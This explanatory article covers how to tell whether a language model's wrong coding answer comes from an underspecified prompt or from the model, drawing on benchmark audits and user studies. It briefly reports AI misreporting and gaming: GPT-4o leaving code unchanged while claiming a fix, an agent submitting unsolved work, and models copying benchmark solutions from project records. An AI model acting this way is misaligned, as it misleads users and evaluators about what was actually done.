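# Why language models give wrong answers to coding requests: telling model limits from insufficient prompts

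## How a coding request can go wrong

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies train these models on enormous amounts of writing and source code, and the models can then turn a request in ordinary English into a working program. Professional programmers use them, and so do people who have never written code. When the resulting program is wrong, the right next step depends on the cause. The request may have left out something the model needed, or it may have been complete and the model got it wrong anyway. The two can look the same to the user. One participant in Tie, Yao and colleagues' study *Should I Give Up Now?* (2024) reported not knowing whether the prompts or ChatGPT were the problem.

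### From a request to a program

A prompt is the text that a user sends to a model. The model processes it as a sequence of tokens, which are short chunks of text, and extends the sequence one token at a time by picking a likely continuation of everything before it. A chat works the same way. In *How coding agents work*, the software developer Simon Willison describes it as a simulated conversation in which the chat software lays out the exchange as a script and the model writes the assistant's next turn. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the software resends the whole script with every new message. The model can therefore draw only on its training and the prompt, and a pricing policy that exists only in a shopkeeper's head is not available to it.

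No step in this procedure checks whether the code works. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) explains that a model trained to predict the next token produces code that resembles its training data, including the bugs. In one experiment, the researchers put three solved examples before each task given to Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. Codex wrote worse code when the examples contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, and adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and may revise a draft as they do so. But reasoning about a program is different from running it, and a chatbot, which only replies with text, leaves the user to run the code.

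A coding agent can run the program itself. Willison defines agents in *What is agentic engineering?*: "Agents run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A coding agent's tools read files, edit them and run commands. The software around the model, called the harness, lists the available tools in the prompt. The model writes a request to use one, such as a command that starts the program. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the conversation. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools. The loop lets an agent try its code and fix what breaks, which Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, called a step change in how useful the models are for producing working code.

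Running a program exposes crashes but does not reveal what the user wanted. An agent can also stop before its work is correct. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports results from 1,750 runs covering 50 tasks and four models. One model submitted work in all its runs, and an outside check found that it had solved the task in 44% of them.

### One request and two totals

Suppose a shop owner asks for code that gives "10% off over $40", and a customer's cart holds three items at $30, $25 and $50, for a total of $105. If the $40 threshold applies to the order total, the whole order qualifies, so the discount is $10.50 and the customer pays $94.50. If it applies to each item, only the $50 item qualifies, so the discount is $5 and the customer pays $100. A program written for either reading would run without an error message and fit the request as written.

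The example adapts one from DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University. Its members built more than fifteen applications with five coding tools, in tests current to November 2025, and sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns. In their version, the rule covers "orders over $40", but the agent takes 10% off the individual items that cost more than $40. DAPLab rightly counts this among the agent's failures with business rules, because the word "orders" makes clear that the discount depends on the order total. The shop owner's request lacks that word, so the same $100.00 result is not clearly the agent's mistake.

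The *intended program* is the behaviour the user wants, whether or not the prompt states it. Suppose the shop owner wants the discount on the order, so the intended program charges $94.50. A *reading* is a behaviour that a reasonable person could take the prompt to mean, and the request above has at least two. An *underspecified prompt* fits two or more programs that behave differently in ways that matter to the user. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) write the set of feasible interpretations of a task description *d* as I(*d*) = {P₁, P₂, …}, and the intended program P* is one member of the set.

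Each half of that definition rules out a case. Every prompt leaves variable names open, but this doesn't make it underspecified, because the user gets the same behaviour whichever names are chosen. And if the owner had wanted 15% off but typed 10%, the prompt would be mistaken rather than underspecified. The intended program would not be among its readings, so even careful interpretation would not recover it.

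Richter and Papadakis give a real case from a set of programming exercises. The task is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. On every trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, wrote code that returned the largest number of any kind, with nothing in the code to indicate that the task could be read another way. The exercise's tests expected the largest whole number.

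### Three kinds of error

To identify the cause of an error, the user asks whether the same model would have succeeded with the missing information. The user tests this by running a *completed prompt*, which is the original prompt with the missing requirements added and nothing else changed.

A *prompt-caused error* disappears when the same model gets the missing information. For example, when the shop owner adds "orders" to the prompt, the total changes from $100.00 to $94.50.

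A *model-caused error* occurs even though the prompt contains what a competent programmer would need. DAPLab's agent made one. Chen and colleagues reported a starker case in 2021. They gave Codex a function with four inputs and asked it to add 3 to *y*, subtract 4 from both *x* and *w*, and return the product of the four numbers. Although the request specified every step, Codex didn't subtract anything from *w* and returned the product of only two of the numbers.

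A *joint error* requires both a gap in the prompt and a failing of the model. For example, the shop's existing code might contain a comment saying that all discounts apply to whole orders, but the agent never opened the file, even though it could have. Or the agent might have listed both readings in its reasoning, then chosen one without telling the owner. One more word in the prompt would have prevented the error, and so would reading the file or asking a one-line question.

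Completing the prompt and rerunning it can't distinguish a joint error, which the prompt and the model both caused, from one caused by the prompt alone, because both disappear. Telling them apart also requires asking whether the model could have avoided the error by acting differently on the original prompt. The answer depends on what we expect of a competent programmer, and people will differ on that. For a throwaway script, for example, choosing a sensible default may be better than interrupting the user with a question.

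| | Model capable: succeeds when the prompt is complete | Model not capable: fails when the prompt is complete |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt sufficient** | Right answer, apart from occasional slips, which are model-caused | Model-caused error |
| **Prompt underspecified** | Prompt-caused error, or a joint error if the model also failed to use a chance to close the gap; sometimes a lucky guess | The gap hides a model-caused error, which remains after the user fills the gap |

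The table has a precedent outside programming. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied systems that look up documents and pass them to a model along with a question. They labelled each case by whether the documents held enough information for a definite answer before looking at the errors. The larger models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did well when the information was there, but when it was missing they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Smaller models frequently failed even when the information was there, so better documents would have helped the larger models more reliably.

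The leading models in that study also answered correctly in 35% to 62% of the cases with insufficient information, so a correct answer is poor evidence that the prompt was sufficient. The models date from 2024 and the questions were factual, so the percentages are weak evidence about code today, but the method of judging the information before the answer still applies.

Researchers who study failed agent runs define causes similarly. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) defines a "decisive error" as a mistake whose correction would turn the failed run into a successful one. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that many studies adopt such a definition but then assign the cause by reading the transcript, which cannot separate a cause from something that merely happened alongside it. The definition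 is useful when someone reruns the task with the suspected mistake corrected and checks whether it succeeds.

The rerun is informative only if nothing else changes. In the Codex experiment with buggy examples, replacing them with correct ones improved the code even though the task descriptions were already complete, so the better prompt removed errors that no missing requirement had caused. A shop owner who adds "orders", switches to a newer model and also asks for extra care will not know which change mattered. The harness has to stay the same too. Jarmak's review of the literature on coding agents concludes that many apparent model failures begin elsewhere in the system, for example in the software that fetches files or in the environment where the code runs. The table does not include these causes.

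### Fault and remedy

People arguing about bad code often confuse the question of whose fault it was with the question of what would fix it. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2014) distinguishes three notions that people run together in everyday talk. Something either is a cause or is not, but responsibility comes in degrees. For example, someone who votes for the winning candidate is less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 one. Blame also depends on what the person knew.

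In the table, a joint error is like the 6–5 vote, because fixing either the prompt or the model would have prevented it. The bottom right cell is like the 11–0 vote. The prompt and the model are each deficient enough to spoil the answer, so fixing only one still leaves it wrong. A user who rewrites the prompt and sees the same failure would therefore be wrong to conclude that the original wording was fine.

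The party at fault is also not always the one who can fix the problem most easily. A shop owner who never noticed the second reading deserves little blame, but the easiest fix is for the owner to add a word. With DAPLab's wording, the agent is at fault because the prompt was already sufficient, but the owner may still get the right program by adding a worked example with the three prices and the total of $94.50. The fix matters more to someone who wants working code by the afternoon, while the cause matters more to someone choosing between models or deciding whether to train staff to write better requests.

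### Hidden tests and pass@k

To grade thousands of programs, most studies use *hidden tests*, automated checks that the researchers keep out of the model's input. A hidden test for the cart would run the program on $30, $25 and $50 and check that the result is $94.50. Chen and colleagues built HumanEval, a set of 164 problems graded this way, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem. Each prompt contained only the opening lines of a function and a description of what it should do.

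Hidden tests are a proxy for the intended program, so they can include requirements the prompt never mentions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example from the Terminal-Bench benchmark. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests check only one location, an agent may fail "through no fault of its own". The benchmark then records an error caused by the prompt as a weakness of the model.

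The usual score is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* generated programs passes all the tests. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues generate a larger number *n* of programs for a problem, count the *c* that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible batches of *k* programs that contain no correct one. With ten programs of which three pass, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. The score for a whole benchmark is the average over its problems. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one try per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

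A gap like that shows that a model can produce the right program more often than it does on the first try, but it doesn't show why. A model that codes both readings of the discount correctly but picks between them at random would have a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@5 of about 97% on tests that accept only $94.50. That difference would have nothing to do with programming skill. Even when a current model fails a task in all of a hundred attempts, the most likely explanation is a broken task, according to Anthropic's guide.

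To diagnose a failure, the user first establishes whether the answer is wrong, and by what standard. The user then checks the prompt for gaps, the code for things that would be errors under any reasonable interpretation of the prompt, and the session record for clues to the cause. Next, the user runs the prompt with the gaps filled, reruns the original unchanged, and tests whether the model can find the fault in its own code. The user considers last whether the model should have asked a question, because that depends on the results of the other steps.

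## First check: is the answer wrong, and by what standard?

When a program fails a test, either the program or the test may be at fault. The program may have a bug, the test may check a requirement that nobody mentioned to the model, or the test may be faulty and reject a program that does everything the user wanted. A user who doesn't first find out which is the case may rewrite a good prompt or give up on a capable model because of a bug in a test.

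The best evidence on how often this happens comes from two audits OpenAI published in 2026. Both examined benchmarks that AI companies had been using to compare their coding models.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, takes its tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. In such projects, someone reports a problem in an *issue*, and a programmer responds with a *pull request*, a proposed code change that often includes new tests. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. Its own fix must pass two sets of hidden tests. Tests in the first set failed before the human fix and passed after it. Those in the second set, called regression tests, passed both times and check that nothing else broke.

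The weakness of this design is that the prompt is an issue describing a problem, while the tests come from a pull request and check one particular solution to it. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from the benchmark and made SWE-bench Verified from 500 that seemed fair.

By early 2026 the best scores on SWE-bench Verified were rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs, and another team rechecked every problem they found. The reviewers concluded that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the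 most capable model or human. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required code details that the description didn't give. In another 18.8%, they checked for functions that the description didn't mention. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

The 59.4% covers only the tasks that gave o3 trouble. The 82 are 16.4% of all 500 tasks, still well above the 5–10% error rate that the research organisation Epoch AI had estimated earlier on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the leading models were already close to that.

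For someone with a failed answer, the relevant figure is the share of flawed tasks among failures. When a strong model struggled with a task in this set, the task was more likely than not to be flawed. The share may be much lower in everyday work, since users who write their own tests know what they asked for.

### Two correct fixes that fail

One of the flawed tasks comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. Pylint includes pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user reported that pyreverse ignored type hints, which are notes in the code that record what type of value a variable holds. In the user's example, a variable `a` had the hint `str`, for text, and the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`.

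The programmer who fixed this wrote a new helper function named `get_annotation`, and the new tests import it by that name, which doesn't appear in the issue. Suppose a model instead makes the diagram show `a : String` by changing an existing function. The tests stop with an import error because `get_annotation` doesn't exist, so the fix fails before any test checks a diagram.

In this case, the test is faulty and needs to be changed. The prompt isn't underspecified, because the user gets the same diagram whatever the helper's name is. If other code in the project already called `get_annotation`, the name would matter and the prompt should have given it.

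A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, went wrong in a different way. Its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` is meant to find roots, which are whole numbers *x* for which *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. According to the issue, the function misses a root when *a* is a multiple of *p*. The example is `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`, where *a* leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 17. Since 0⁵ is also 0, *x* = 0 is a root, but the function didn't return it.

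A model can fix this by adding a check for that case. But the human pull request fixed three issues, and its summary also lists new support for composite moduli (values of *p* that are not prime). The tests cover all three issues, but the task description covers only one. OpenAI found that models often made the described fix correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

Unlike the name of a helper, these missing requirements change what the program does. If the maintainers wanted all three fixes, the prompt left out two of them. If they wanted only the one they described, the tests check for too much. OpenAI has described this same mismatch both ways, as "wide tests" in its February audit and as "underspecified prompts" in its next one.

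### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February, OpenAI advised other companies to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Ganhotra (2026) recounts in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that the advice lasted five months. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July OpenAI published an audit of those tasks.

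OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter used the prompts, tests and models' attempts to flag 286 tasks as possibly broken. In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task several times, then a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. That review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and retracted its recommendation. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they would have missed any flaws in the other 445.

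OpenAI sorted the flaws into four main types. The table illustrates them with the shop's three-item cart, for which the intended total is $94.50.

| Flaw | What it would look like in the shop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict test | The test calls a function named `apply_discount`, but the request gave no name | A correct program fails |
| Underspecified prompt | The request reads "10% off over $40", and the test accepts only $94.50 | A program written for the other reading fails |
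| Low-coverage test | The test tries only a cart with one $50 item, which costs $45 under both readings | A wrong program passes |
| Misleading prompt | The request reads "10% off each item over $40", and the test accepts only $94.50 | A program that follows the request fails |

The engineers and the agents disagreed most about low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published no labels for individual tasks, so outsiders can't check these judgements one by one.

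### Ambiguity that the existing code resolves

OpenAI counted a prompt as underspecified only if the hidden tests enforced a requirement that a programmer could not reasonably have inferred. To decide this, the investigating agents worked inside the project, where they could read the neighbouring code, run the tests and see where the models' attempts usually failed. If the project's conventions made the missing requirement clear, the ambiguity was an ordinary one that a capable model should resolve.

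The shop's files might already contain the answer, in an existing rule that gives 15% off over $80 and compares the $80 with the order total. An agent that overlooks this rule and charges $100.00 makes a joint error. If the shop has never offered a discount, the agent has no such rule to find, and the same $100.00 charge results from the prompt. The same is true for a chatbot that received only the one-line request, because it can't see the shop's files.

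Hindsight can bias the judgement. The engineers in the audit saw the tests and the reference solution along with the problem statement, and a requirement can look obvious to someone who already knows the answer. Users have the same difficulty when they judge their own requests.

### Memorised solutions

A model can also pass a test that it couldn't fairly be expected to pass from the prompt alone. One task from Django, a framework for building websites, has tests that require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025, solved the task, and in its written reasoning it recalled that Django had added the parameter in about version 4.1 or 4.2. This was one of 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI had judged them almost impossible.

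To see how extensive the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about the benchmark's tasks for up to 15 turns each. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. For one task, Gemini gave both when provided with only the task's ID number.

Memory can therefore hide a gap in a prompt. GPT-5.2 passed the Django task even though the description was incomplete. It would probably have failed with a similar description of a private project, because its training data would not have included the release notes. When one model passes and another fails on the same prompt, the reason may likewise be a difference in training data rather than in programming ability. Agents can also find the answer while they work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*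 reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Epoch AI deletes the later part of those records before its own runs and blocks network access.

### Wrong programs that pass

Weak tests cause the opposite mistake. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gave three models 212 small tasks from the history of eight open-source C projects. Each prompt contained the affected file and, in most cases, the human programmer's message describing the change. The researchers ran the project's own tests where they could, and then two doctoral students checked every patch by hand.

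The gap was widest for FFmpeg, a large project for processing audio and video. Test suites were available for 56 of GPT-4o's 75 FFmpeg patches, and all 56 passed, but the students judged only 10 of the 75 correct. At least 46 of the patches that passed were therefore wrong.

This happened because the human programmers had often fixed a bug without adding a test for it. Passing the existing tests therefore shows only that the patch broke nothing they cover. Returning the file unchanged is enough to pass them, and GPT-4o did that in eight of the FFmpeg tasks. In a task from another project, it changed nothing, but its response confidently described the bug as fixed.

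GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the other two models, Ministral3 and Qwen3-Coder, are small enough to run on a laptop, so the success rates are weak evidence about current models. But the weakness of the tests doesn't depend on the model, because a test suite that doesn't check the requested change will pass an unchanged program.

Chong and colleagues also found a misleading prompt. The description of a new function asked it to return 0 when its input was not a JSON object. All three models wrote code to return 0, while the human version returned −1. Anyone who used the human code as the standard would have marked the models wrong for following their instructions. The models did make other errors, since all three programs referred to parts of the project that didn't exist, and none would compile.

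### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Code can do what the user wants and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers. FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, grades by the maintainers' stricter standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, from June 2026. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks and set out what a patch would need before they would merge it into the project. Some criteria, such as correct behaviour, are blockers, and a patch that fails one scores zero. Others, such as readability, only affect the size of the score.

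The method guards against some flaws in the older benchmarks. When a patch uses a different function name or error message from the reference solution, a language model can adapt the tests to the patch, which would help with a case like `get_annotation`. Each task's writer also tries to write a wrong solution that passes and a correct one that fails, and tightens or loosens the criteria accordingly.

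One task shows how the merge standard differs from a test of behaviour. The task was to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it wherever the program prints a warning. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 printed the first line through the new function and the rest directly to the same output. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of that text would pass. The patch fails the maintainer's criteria because if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` prints, the first line will go to one place and the rest to another.

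Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, puts more weight on what it calls thoroughness, which covers unstated conditions that an agent should infer from the request and the code. For example, if the request describes a bug in one part of the program that also exists in a parallel part, the agent should fix both. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison published in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

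The model's code may work more than half the time despite its score of 49.1%. A patch that clears every blocker can still lose points for style, so the share of patches that clear them is at least as high as the score. A blocked patch may also work, as the `LOG_WARNING()` case shows. Cognition considers current models very good at following long, careful specifications, and blames much of the remaining difficulty on unstated intentions. The scores alone can't confirm this, because version 2.0 also has larger tasks than the previous version.

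The benchmark also relies on Cognition and its maintainers to decide what an agent should infer. It seems fair to expect an agent to fix the same bug in a parallel part of the program, but not to add composite moduli to the SymPy fix. Many cases will fall between these two. Cognition said in June that it had no plans to publish the tasks, so readers cannot judge those cases themselves.

### Checking a single failed answer

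A user with one disappointing program can run a small version of these audits.

1. Write down one input, the result the program gave and the result you wanted. For the shop, these are the three prices, $100.00 and $94.50. Work out the wanted result by hand, in case the mistake is in the test.
2. If the test failed over a name, a file location or the wording of a message, find out whether anything else depends on that detail. If nothing does, change the test and run it again.
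3. Look for words in the prompt that require the wanted result, as "orders" would in the shop's request. If they are there, the program is wrong. If the words require a different result from the one you wanted, the prompt is mistaken.
4. If the prompt doesn't settle the matter, look in the files and earlier messages that the model could read. A rule there makes the program wrong by a standard the model could have found. If there is no such rule, the requirement is unstated. It helps to ask a colleague who doesn't know the wanted result to read the same material.
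5. If the tests pass but the program still seems wrong, run the tests for the change on the old code. FrontierCode applies this check to the tests that agents write: they must fail on the code as it was before the change. A test that passes on both versions can't detect the change. Be especially careful with tests that the model wrote itself, since they may repeat its misreading. Then try an input on which the possible readings give different results, such as the three-item cart rather than a single $50 item.
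6. If the program behaves correctly but you would still refuse the code, write down why. "Use the existing discount function" is a requirement too, and steps 3 and 4 will show whether the model had any way of knowing it.

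## Reading the prompt for missing information

Once a user confirms that a program is wrong, the easiest next step is to reread the prompt for missing information. But every prompt leaves something out, so the user also has to decide which omissions the model should have handled.

### What a coding prompt has to carry

To write a program, a programmer needs to know its goal, its inputs and outputs, the unusual cases it must handle, the versions of the language and libraries, any error messages and the surrounding code. The prompt doesn't have to contain all of this, because a coding agent can look some of it up. The table uses the shop's discount as an example.

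| Information | What the shop owner could write | Where an agent might find it otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Take 10% off orders over $40 | An older rule or a comment, if there is one |
| Inputs and outputs | The function receives a list of prices and returns the total in dollars | The code that will call the function |
| Edge cases | Delivery charges don't count towards the $40 | Existing tests or discount rules |
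| Versions | The website runs on PHP 8.3 | The project's configuration files |
| Error messages | The full text of the crash report | The agent's own run, if the crash happens there too |
| Surrounding code | Use the shop's existing rounding function | The project's files |

A chatbot given only the one-line request has to rely on convention, which suggests rounding prices to the cent but doesn't settle whether delivery counts towards the $40.

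Some developers keep information that applies to every request in an instruction file. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), a study of these files for the coding tool Cursor, found that they contain facts about the project, coding conventions, general guidelines, instructions aimed at the model and examples. Checking a prompt for missing information therefore includes reading any such files. Other developers put the details into each request. One respondent quoted in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) includes file names, function names, variable names and error messages.

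Most requests to coding agents state the problem and give little or nothing else. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) found this in 88% of 718 opening requests from real sessions, which *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) had collected from public projects. The same was true of only 7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro.

Kim and colleagues tested which details matter by removing one kind of information at a time from 192 bug-fixing tasks in those two benchmarks and having four models attempt each version. Removing the steps for reproducing the bug, the details of the user's system and extras such as links lowered the success rate by only 1.8 percentage points in total. Removing the description of what the program should do instead lowered it by another 8 points. For new features, the most useful addition was the reason for wanting the feature, which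 raised the success rate by 3.4 points on average, although the effect was clear for only one of the four models. Casual wording made no measurable difference.

Even so, agents often fixed bugs without being told the desired behaviour. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 48.1% of the bugs when the request described only the problem and 56.6% when it also described the desired behaviour. The experiment didn't include the strongest models of August 2026, which might infer more. The averages also don't show how much a missing detail can matter for a particular bug. For example, a bug that appears on only one operating system may be impossible to find unless the user names the system.

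Even when the opening request is sparse, the model may have received more information in later messages. Baumann and colleagues found that users corrected the agent, rejected its work, reported a failure or interrupted it in about half of all turns. A fact missing from the first message may appear in one of these later ones, so it is worth rereading everything the user sent before the error.

### Four kinds of gap

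*Towards Detecting Prompt Knowledge Gaps for Improved LLM-guided Issue Resolution* (Ehsani, Pathak and Chatterjee, 2025) examines 433 ChatGPT conversations that developers had linked to in GitHub issues. Two of the researchers read the prompts and labelled four kinds of gap.

A prompt has *missing context* when it leaves out background such as the developer's goal, earlier attempts, the relevant code or the error log. One developer asked how to make a Python library "suspend-aware" but didn't explain what the library did or what framework it used. ChatGPT's answer relied on functions that don't exist.

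*Missing specification* means that the prompt lacks technical facts, such as the programming language, the version of a framework or a limit on running time. For example, the shop owner might ask a chatbot for a discount function without mentioning that the website runs on PHP.

*Multiple context* means that one conversation mixes several problems. In one example, a developer asked about putting Python code in a website, running Python inside a web page and creating a web server. The excess information makes it hard to tell what each message refers to.

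*Unclear instructions* are vague, garbled or open to more than one interpretation. One prompt read "noe to how to run all togathor and display in website". *What Makes ChatGPT Effective for Software Issue Resolution?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2025), the team's follow-up study, describes a developer who asked for a "load generator" in the Go language, got an unrelated answer and then explained that the load was meant for the computer's processor.

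The load generator request is underspecified, but many prompts with one of the four gaps are not. A model may still interpret a badly spelled request correctly, and if a prompt leaves out the Python version, the same program may work in every recent one.

### Open issues and closed issues

Ehsani and colleagues then compared conversations in open and closed GitHub issues. They found at least one gap in 334 of 749 prompts (44.6%) in open issues, compared with 107 of 849 (12.6%) in closed issues. Missing context was by far the most common gap in both groups.

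The comparison can't show that gaps in the prompts kept the issues open, because the researchers assumed that conversations in closed issues had helped and those in open issues had not. A maintainer may close an issue for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, and an issue may stay open because nobody had time to apply a good answer.

Hard issues could also produce this pattern, even if the prompts had no effect. They stay open longer and are harder to describe, because a developer who doesn't understand a bug can't know which facts about it matter. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't account for difficulty.

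Counting prompts rather than conversations also exaggerates the difference between open and closed issues. When an answer fails, the developer tends to write again, and each new message can add another gap to the count. Open issues had 4.4 prompts per conversation and closed ones 3.2. Missing context was nearly four times as common in open issues when measured by prompts (35% against 9%), but about two and a half times as common when measured by conversations (52% against 21%).

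The study also tested whether automatic measures of the conversation, such as the number of spelling mistakes and code snippets, could predict whether an issue was closed. The predictions were right 62% of the time. Always guessing "closed" would have been right 60.5% of the time, since 262 of the 433 conversations belonged to closed issues. A tool that scores prompts on such measures would therefore be little help in predicting whether the answer will be good.

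The follow-up offers some evidence on difficulty. Ehsani and colleagues classed 62% of its 686 conversations as helpful, mainly because developers praised the answer, built on it or used the suggested code. The issues behind unhelpful conversations involved 11% more developers on average, but took only 0.2% longer to resolve. The number of comments and the length of the discussion did not differ reliably. Helpful conversations were associated with larger code changes, which would be surprising if ChatGPT had helped only with easy issues. The kind of issue mattered somewhat. Conversations about compatibility and compilation errors were helpful 67% of the time, compared with 55% for those about performance and restructuring code. Difficulty probably explains part of the original contrast, but these measures are too crude to show how much.

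Both studies are also limited by their age. The conversations in the first one date from 2023 and used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 through a website, where the model had only what the developer pasted in. A current agent working inside the project could open the missing files. The four categories are still a useful guide to what to look for, but the 44.6% figure is not an estimate of how often gaps in a prompt lead to bad answers today.

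### Missing facts or wrong words?

Beginners often suspect that a model misunderstands them because they don't know the right technical terms. In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation against another, that beginners leave out facts the model needs.

The study used 1,749 prompts written by 80 students who had each taken exactly one programming course. Each student worked on eight small problems. For each one, the student saw a few inputs with the correct outputs and had to describe the function in words. An OpenAI model from the Codex family wrote the code from the description and the function's opening line, without seeing the examples. If the code failed, the student could revise the description or give up.

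To test the effect of vocabulary, the researchers took 953 of the prompts and marked the words that students used for 12 programming concepts. They made 65 substitutions, such as replacing "whole numbers" with "integers". GPT-4o mini and two Llama 3.1 models wrote programs from the prompts before and after each substitution. Replacing a student's unusual term with the standard one never reliably improved the programs.

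Some swaps in the other direction lowered success, such as calling a list a "set" or asking the function to "print" its result instead of returning it. These words did harm because they changed the task. In Python, a set is a different kind of collection from a list, and printing a result shows it on the screen without passing it back to the rest of the program.

To test the effect of missing facts, experienced programming teachers listed what a prompt for each problem needed to state. They then checked the lists against 290 series of prompts, each from one student working on one problem. One problem was to calculate a grocery bill with sales tax. A student's first prompt explained how to multiply prices by quantities, add them up and apply the tax. For one example bill this gives 15.4401, but the correct output was 15.44. The student added a sentence about shortening the result to two decimal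 places, and the new program passed.

A student's last prompt succeeded 90% of the time when it contained every fact on the list and 29% of the time when at least one was missing. Newer models showed a similar gap on the same prompts, with success rates of 86% versus 46% for GPT-4o and 57% versus 16% for the larger Llama model.

Many students responded to a failure by rewording their prompts. Some series of edits looped back to a wrong result the student had already seen. Only 30% of these series ended in success, compared with 72% of the others. Most students who got out of such a loop did so by adding a fact or more detail.

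The study's vocabulary experiment is stronger evidence than its comparison of complete and incomplete prompts, because only the chosen words changed between runs. In the comparison, the teachers based their lists partly on prompts that had succeeded, and students who remembered every fact may also have written better prompts in other ways. The grocery bill example avoids the second problem because the student changed only the rounding.

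Some prompts succeeded even though a fact was missing, for example because the function's name supplied it. Others failed with every fact present, so checking them for missing facts would not have revealed the problem. One of these asked for the total mass of the planets in a collection and said to add an entry "if the key is a planet". The collection was named `planets`, and the model's code checked whether each entry was in `planets`, which is true of every entry.

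### Requirements that never reach the prompt

The students left facts out even though they could see the correct outputs, and people with more experience also do this. In *Exploring the Challenges and Opportunities of AI-assisted Codebase Generation*, Eibl, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay (2025) watched eight graduate students and eight professional developers use assistants that create or edit whole projects. Each participant received three task descriptions and wrote a prompt for each while thinking aloud.

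Of the 48 prompts, 47 described what the program should do, and 23 described its screens and buttons. Only nine covered error handling, and three included an example that could serve as a test. The participants thought aloud as they worked, and in 20 of the 48 tasks the prompt omitted a requirement that the participant had just mentioned. Thirteen of the 16 participants left out a requirement in this way at least once. After seeing the result, one of them realised that the prompt should have included an instruction for the program to keep checking for input.

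The assistants also made mistakes of their own. They ignored existing code in 12 of the 24 tasks that involved editing a project, and in three tasks they ignored requirements that the prompt stated outright. Participants rated the results 2.8 out of 5 on average. None of the 12 types of information that Eibl and colleagues counted was clearly associated with higher ratings, so the study doesn't show that fuller prompts would have satisfied people. The sample is small, and half the participants used a tool built on GPT-3.5, which would do poorly on these tasks however good the prompt was.

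### A checklist for one prompt

Another way to find out what prompts lack is to see what makes failing ones work. In *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation*, Midolo, Tufano and colleagues (2026) collected short Python tasks that a model had failed ten times out of ten. The researchers gave the model the error messages from the tests. If it then wrote a working program, they had it rewrite the prompt so that the prompt alone would lead to one. They compared 627 successful rewrites with the original prompts. Of the rewrites, 44% spelled out the format of the inputs or outputs, 24% added examples, 23% stated conditions that the result must meet, and 12% said which errors to report.

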